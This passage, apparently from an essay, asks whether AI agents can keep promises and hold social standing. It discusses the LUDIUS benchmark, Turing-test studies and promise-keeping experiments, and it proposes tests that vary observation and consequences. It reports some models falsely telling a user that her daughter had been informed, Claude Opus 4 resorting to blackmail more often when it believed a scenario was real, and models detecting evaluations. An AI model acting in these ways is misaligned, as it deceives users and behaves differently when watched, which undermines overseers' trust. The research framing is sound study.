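In another episode, Nadia felt shaky and dizzy and asked for something sweet. The robot was supposed to bring her some food and fetch her daughter Claire from the bedroom. Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3 brought an apple, called to Claire from where she couldn't hear them, and then told Nadia that Claire knew.

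If a person did this in a real household, Emily would miss her deadline and might not rely on him again, and Claire would be angry when she found out. In LUDIUS, the only consequence is that the episode counts as a failure. Before the next episode, every model receives a history of the week in which the robot has always behaved correctly, whatever the model did. A robot that told Aria about her fiancé's surprise slideshow would begin the next episode with a record of having kept the secret.

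Kim and colleagues do this so that they can mark each episode separately, and they acknowledge that it leaves out the accumulated consequences of the robot's errors. This is reasonable for measuring skills. If an early mistake affected later episodes, a model might fail forty of them because of one bad answer, and it would be hard to tell which skills it lacked. But it also removes the stakes, because Emily's past with the robot is the same for every model, so a model's mistakes can't reduce her trust.

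Because the history is fixed, the model under test has to keep promises that a scriptwriter made for it, while its own are not carried forward. Before each episode, a separate program extracts facts from the history for the robot to look up, including any promises the robot has made. The model may have said something quite different on the day, or nothing at all. A new manager also has to honour promises that her predecessor made for the company, but she has to keep her own as well.

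A poor result in any of these tests may still matter to the model's developer, which may lose customers and retrain the model as a result, but the model itself has no stake in the score.

### What people see in a chatbot

A system's score on these tests may not affect what its users think of it. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026. 89% said they had interacted with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent, nearly always a chatbot, and 63.5% agreed that current AI agents in general have social intelligence.

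The respondents first read a definition of social intelligence, which may have influenced them, and an online sample of this size can't represent the whole country. When they described what makes an agent seem socially intelligent, 36% mentioned how it handles a conversation, 31.5% its humanlike way of communicating and 29.5% its ability to recognise emotions. Only 12% mentioned remembering things from one session to the next. They were much less sure that agents act with purpose and follow their own intentions, with answers split almost evenly between agreement, disagreement and neutrality.

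Mathur and colleagues recommend that tests distinguish between what an agent reliably does and the social intelligence that users attribute to it. An example from LUDIUS shows why this distinction is needed. "I've told Claire" is a warm and reassuring thing to say to someone who feels ill, and Nadia would probably give the robot credit for saying it, but the simulator's records show that Claire never heard the news.

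Standing comes from how people treat a system, so what they attribute to it could matter even when they are mistaken. If enough people took a chatbot's word as binding, it would begin to gain standing, however poorly it did on a benchmark. But the people in this survey mostly credited agents with good manners and perceptiveness, which people can also see in someone they wouldn't trust with a loan. Only six of the 200 mentioned being trustworthy, and the researchers' list of abilities has no category for keeping promises or answering for mistakes.

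## What would a test of social participation have to show?

A machine that could predict what a trustworthy person would do, and then did it, would pass any test that only compared their behaviour. Similarly, a swindler may repay ten small loans on time so that somebody will trust him with a large one. Until he disappears with the money, his record looks just like an honest borrower's. A better test would include situations in which keeping a promise would only disadvantage whoever made it, because a swindler would then have no reason to keep it. Even then, a good enough imitator might keep the promise simply because people do.

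### Passing for a person

Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, is a comparison of this kind. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in a game where a man pretends to be a woman. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, his famous figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about machines around 2000, so they are not a pass mark.

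In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 284 people. After five minutes, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. It was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When told only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. In a later round of 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% with the same kind of character, and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results may understate what current models can do.

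Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Nobody could check the answers afterwards, so if GPT-4.5 said it had a lecture on Monday, no one would notice that it didn't turn up. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026), Jones says the test "is a game about lying for the models". It rewards a machine for describing a life it doesn't have, without making it answer for what it says, as a participant in social life must.

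The result also depends on the judge. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers to questions about stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding, then showed judges one human answer and one machine answer to the same story. When the machine answer came from GPT-5, people did only slightly better than guessing at picking out the human one, with a sensitivity of 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance. GPT-5 scored 2.01 when it judged the same kind of pair. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors was right 92.5% of the time, so the text contained differences that people mostly missed.

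A longer conversation helps a judge detect imitation only if the judge is capable. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), language models tried to detect other models that were imitating them. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude detected it 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. Ministral, a weaker model, was poor at detecting Gemini however many turns it had.

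Rapaport (2026) argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* that there is no single Turing test, and that whether a system really is intelligent matters less than whether we take it to be. The second point applies fairly well to social participation, because a system's social standing comes from how others treat it. But the interrogators in Turing's game accept the machine only because they think it is somebody else. It would lose its standing as soon as they found out, like the murderer in Barry Smith's example who passes for the owner of his victim's house.

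### Is a flamingo a fowl?

Kennedy and Phillips (2023), in *The Participation Game*, propose a test in which everybody knows from the start which players are machines. It is a version of the parlour game *Categories* for four to six players, at least one of them artificial. The players draw a random letter and race to write a word beginning with it for each of a dozen or so categories. For F, a player might write Fargo for a film and flamingo for a fowl. The players then argue about doubtful words and settle each dispute by majority vote. An approved word scores 2 points if nobody else wrote it and 1 if somebody did, and a rejected word scores nothing. The game ends after an agreed time, such as half an hour, or when a player reaches an agreed score, such as 21.

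The vote creates a small institutional fact. If most players accept that a flamingo counts as a fowl, then in that game it does, which fits Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C". The machine can propose a word, defend it and object to other players' words. By the definitions used so far, it is participating, although all it can lose is the game.

Kennedy and Phillips think a winning machine would show that a machine can influence the categories people use, even when those people know it is a machine. They don't claim that it would think or understand as people do. They suggest starting with typed chat and moving through voice, video and virtual reality to humanoid robots, because tone and gesture also help to persuade.

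Under its current rules, the game may not show even this much. Twelve categories at 2 points each come to 24, which is more than the 21 needed to win. A machine with a huge vocabulary could write twelve correct words that nobody else thought of and win in the first round without an argument. Counting only disputed words would be better.

The test would also reveal more if it followed each dispute into later rounds. Suppose the machine persuades the other players that a flamingo is a fowl by arguing that any large bird people have eaten should count. In the next round the letter is O, and a rival writes "ostrich". The machine's argument also covers ostriches, so it should vote for the word even though it would lose the lead. Researchers could record how often it does so, and whether the other players keep using the wider category after the machine leaves. A machine that won every vote but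 ignored its own arguments in the next round would be persuasive but not committed to what it said.

### Why people keep their word

Economists have spent two decades studying why people keep promises when they could profit by breaking them. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) used a game for two players, here called Anna and Ben. If Anna doesn't trust Ben, each gets $5. If she does, Ben can take $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can roll a die, which gives him $10 and her a five-in-six chance of $12. Rolling therefore costs him $4 and is worth $10 to her on average. If Anna gets nothing, she can't be sure that Ben didn't roll.

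In some games Ben could first send Anna a message, and many players in his position promised to roll. Players were more trustworthy when messages were possible, and they were more likely to roll if they thought their partner expected it. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion. Ben's promise raises Anna's expectations, and he would feel guilty about disappointing her.

The wording of a promise matters too. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players send either a ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. So a machine or person that only produced a standard promise would be a poor subject for such an experiment.

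Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, noticed a problem with using guilt to explain why people keep promises. When Ben makes Anna a promise, she expects him to keep it and he becomes obliged to do so. If he then keeps it, he may be trying not to disappoint her, or he may simply want to keep his word. To separate these motives, Vanberg needed people who faced the expectation without having made the promise.

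He brought 192 students to a laboratory in Jena and paired them to exchange short messages. In this version of the game either player could become the decider, so they often promised each other to roll. The computer then chose a decider in each pair and gave half the deciders a new partner from another pair. Deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners didn't know whether a switch had happened. Partners who had received a promise therefore expected about as much from a stranger as from the person who had made the promise.

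The table shows what deciders did after promising to roll. They also guessed, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly their partner expected them to roll.

| The decider's partner | Deciders who rolled | Expectation they attributed to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Had received the decider's own promise | 73% | 0.80 |
| Was new, and had received someone else's promise | 54% | 0.76 |
| Was new, and had received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

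The difference between 0.80 and 0.76 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 73% to 54% probably isn't. Partners who had not received a promise expected less, but this made almost no difference to what deciders did. Vanberg concludes that people want to keep their own word, whatever others expect.

This result doesn't seem to hold for every kind of promise. In a 2019 experiment in Rome, 226 students used Vanberg's switch in the original trust game, where only one side can send a message. Players who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for the partner they had promised and 70% for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. The rate fell to 59% for a new partner who had received no promise, as guilt aversion predicts. Two people who exchange promises may feel that they have an agreement, which a one-sided message doesn't create. Researchers who adapt the experiment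 to machines should try both versions.

### Putting an agent in Ben's place

An AI agent could play the decider, with people or other agents as partners. The payoffs would have to be useful to it, so they could be credits for computing time it needs to finish a long task. Taking everything would give it 14 credits, and rolling would give it 10.

Researchers could then vary whether consequences persist. In half the games, an agent that breaks a promise would have less money, access or trust in later rounds, while in the other half everything would reset. Separately, they could give the agent good reason to believe either that somebody will read its choices or that nobody will.

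Penalties usually depend on somebody noticing the broken promise, so if partners imposed them, the effect of being penalised would be hard to separate from the effect of being noticed. An automatic ledger could solve this by lowering the agent's credit rating after a broken promise, without any person needing to look at the choice. Later partners would see only the rating.

The table gives some possible results, with invented percentages of promises kept.

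| Persist, observed | Persist, unobserved | Reset, observed | Reset, unobserved | What the pattern would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 20 | 20 | Prudence: the agent avoids penalties |
| 95 | 20 | 95 | 20 | Performance: the agent behaves well for an audience |
| 95 | 20 | 20 | 20 | Prudence in an agent that doubts the ledger works by itself |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Acceptance of the norm, or a fixed habit |
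| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | No more than the words of a promise |

An agent that keeps its promises only while it faces penalties for breaking them is prudent, and its behaviour is no evidence that it accepts the norm. Repeated rounds can reveal this prudence, because the penalty for breaking a promise shrinks as fewer rounds remain. Suppose there are eight rounds, and breaking a promise gains the agent 4 credits but loses it 1 credit in every remaining round. A purely prudent agent would keep a promise in the second round, when breaking it would lose 6 credits later, but break one in the sixth, when the later loss is only 2 credits. An agent that thinks promises are binding would keep one even in the eighth round, when there is no later penalty.

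Prudence doesn't rule out acceptance, since Paul may believe that he owes Ruth fifty dollars and also worry about losing her trust. The games that reset and go unobserved therefore matter most. There, we can use Vanberg's switch to measure what the agent's own promise adds:

$$W = k_{\text{own}} - k_{\text{switched}}$$

Here $k_{\text{own}}$ is how often the agent rolls for a partner it has made a promise to, and $k_{\text{switched}}$ is how often it rolls for a new partner who has the same promise from someone else. For Vanberg's students, $W$ was 73 − 54 = 19 percentage points. An agent that rolled 90% of the time for everyone might be very generous, but its $W$ would be zero because its promises would not affect how often it rolled.

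The students are a fair comparison, because they never met the same partner twice and so had no reputation to protect. They might still have behaved well for the experimenter. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this by repeating the 2006 game with a double-blind procedure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original. But in another trust game, cooperation was 10% higher when the partner could see for certain what the player had done.

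A high $W$ could still come from a habit that training has fixed. To test for this, researchers could change the reasons for keeping the promise. A partner might release the agent ("keep the credits, I don't need them"), or turn out to have obtained the promise by lying. In either case, an agent that understands promising should stop treating itself as bound. It should also explain itself without being asked when it breaks a promise for a good reason, and object when somebody breaks a promise to it.

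A perfect imitator could also do all this. More rounds would not help, because by then the two explanations predict the same behaviour. By Fenoglio's criterion, a position in a practice, even a flawless record of this kind would leave the question open. I think the test would still be worth running, since most machines would probably fail much earlier and we would learn where they fail.

### Can an agent believe that nobody is watching?

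The design needs games in which the agent thinks it is unobserved, but a model that suspects it is being tested may never think so. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More capable models have come out since, and they may well be better at this.

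Such suspicions seem to change behaviour. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. But Vanberg's objection to the guilt experiments applies here too, because nobody assigned these beliefs at random. A model that was going to refuse anyway might be more likely to call the story a test, in which case the belief would not explain the refusal.

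Lying to the agent about who is watching would soon stop working, because models learn from published papers. Vanberg avoided deception by truthfully telling his students that half of them would switch partners. Similarly, researchers could tell an agent that in certain games the software deletes each choice and keeps only the totals. This would have to be true, and the agent would have to believe it. Researchers could also count broken promises in an agent's everyday work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Assigning penalties at random would be much harder there, because some of the harm would fall on real customers.

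### Whose promise is it?

A penalty in one round of a test means little to an agent that has forgotten the round before. Many systems start each session with no memory of the last, so the agent would need notes that carry over and that it can't secretly edit. These notes would have to record what the agent actually promised, not a scripted history like the one LUDIUS gives its household robot.

The notes would also let researchers try a new kind of switch, in which they give an agent another agent's notes and tell it truthfully where they came from. If the agent keeps the other agent's promises as reliably as its own, then who made a promise doesn't affect how reliably the agent keeps it. This could be a fault or a sensible policy, depending on whether the two agents are supposed to act for the same party.

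The same problem is harder when a model runs as several copies. If one copy promises to roll and another takes the credits, it is unclear whether anybody has broken a promise. The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as one agent. The simplest choice is probably the account that holds the credits, whichever copy is using it. They would also have to tell the agent what they chose, because a copy that expects to vanish after the round has little reason to protect the account.

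Testing many copies of one model also makes it easy to overestimate the evidence. A thousand runs are more like a thousand decisions by one person than like decisions by a thousand people. Although 192 people took part in Vanberg's experiment, he treated each of its six sessions as a single independent observation. A convincing result about machines would need several models from different developers.

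It also matters who loses the credits. If they belong to the company that runs the agent, an agent that keeps more promises when credits are at stake may only be following instructions to protect the company's budget. Researchers could compare penalties taken from the company's account with penalties taken from credits that only the agent can spend. If only the company's losses changed its behaviour, the agent would be protecting the company's stake, as a careful employee would, rather than its own.

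### What only the records can show

Even an agent that passed all these tests would have no standing unless others gave it some. The experiment should therefore also record how partners who know the agent is a machine treat it. People rely on vending machines without thinking that the machines owe them anything, and if one takes their money and delivers nothing, they ask the owner for a refund. We would have more reason to say that partners held the agent to its word if they complained to it directly, listened to its excuse, and perhaps forgave it. It would also be evidence of standing if they refused to deal with that agent again but kept trading with other agents from the same company, or if they repaid their debts to it when they could have avoided doing so.

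A laboratory experiment can establish whether an agent keeps promises that it would gain by breaking, what makes it stop, and whether it gives its own promises more weight than someone else's. It can also show whether ordinary people are willing to treat a machine as bound by its promises during the experiment, but not that a society does, because the experimenter writes and enforces the rules. A student who loses credits to the machine can't take it to court, and no bank will check the machine's score before lending to it.

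Kennedy and Phillips list several relationships that a society might adapt for artificial participants, including those between pets and owners, children and parents, companies and managers, and trainees and supervising professionals. Each divides rights and accountability differently, and they think it is too early to say which would work best. To find out which one a society has chosen, we would have to look at its contracts, credit registers, court judgments and complaint files.

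Such records might name an agent as the borrower even though its owner quietly pays whenever it defaults, so an investigator would have to check who made the payments. She would also want to know whether the agent's objections had ever changed a decision. She could learn little about its motives from the records, though.

The best evidence would probably be a routine record, such as a lender's file showing that an agent disputed a debt, lost, paid from its own funds, and borrowed again a year later at a higher rate, without anyone billing its owner.
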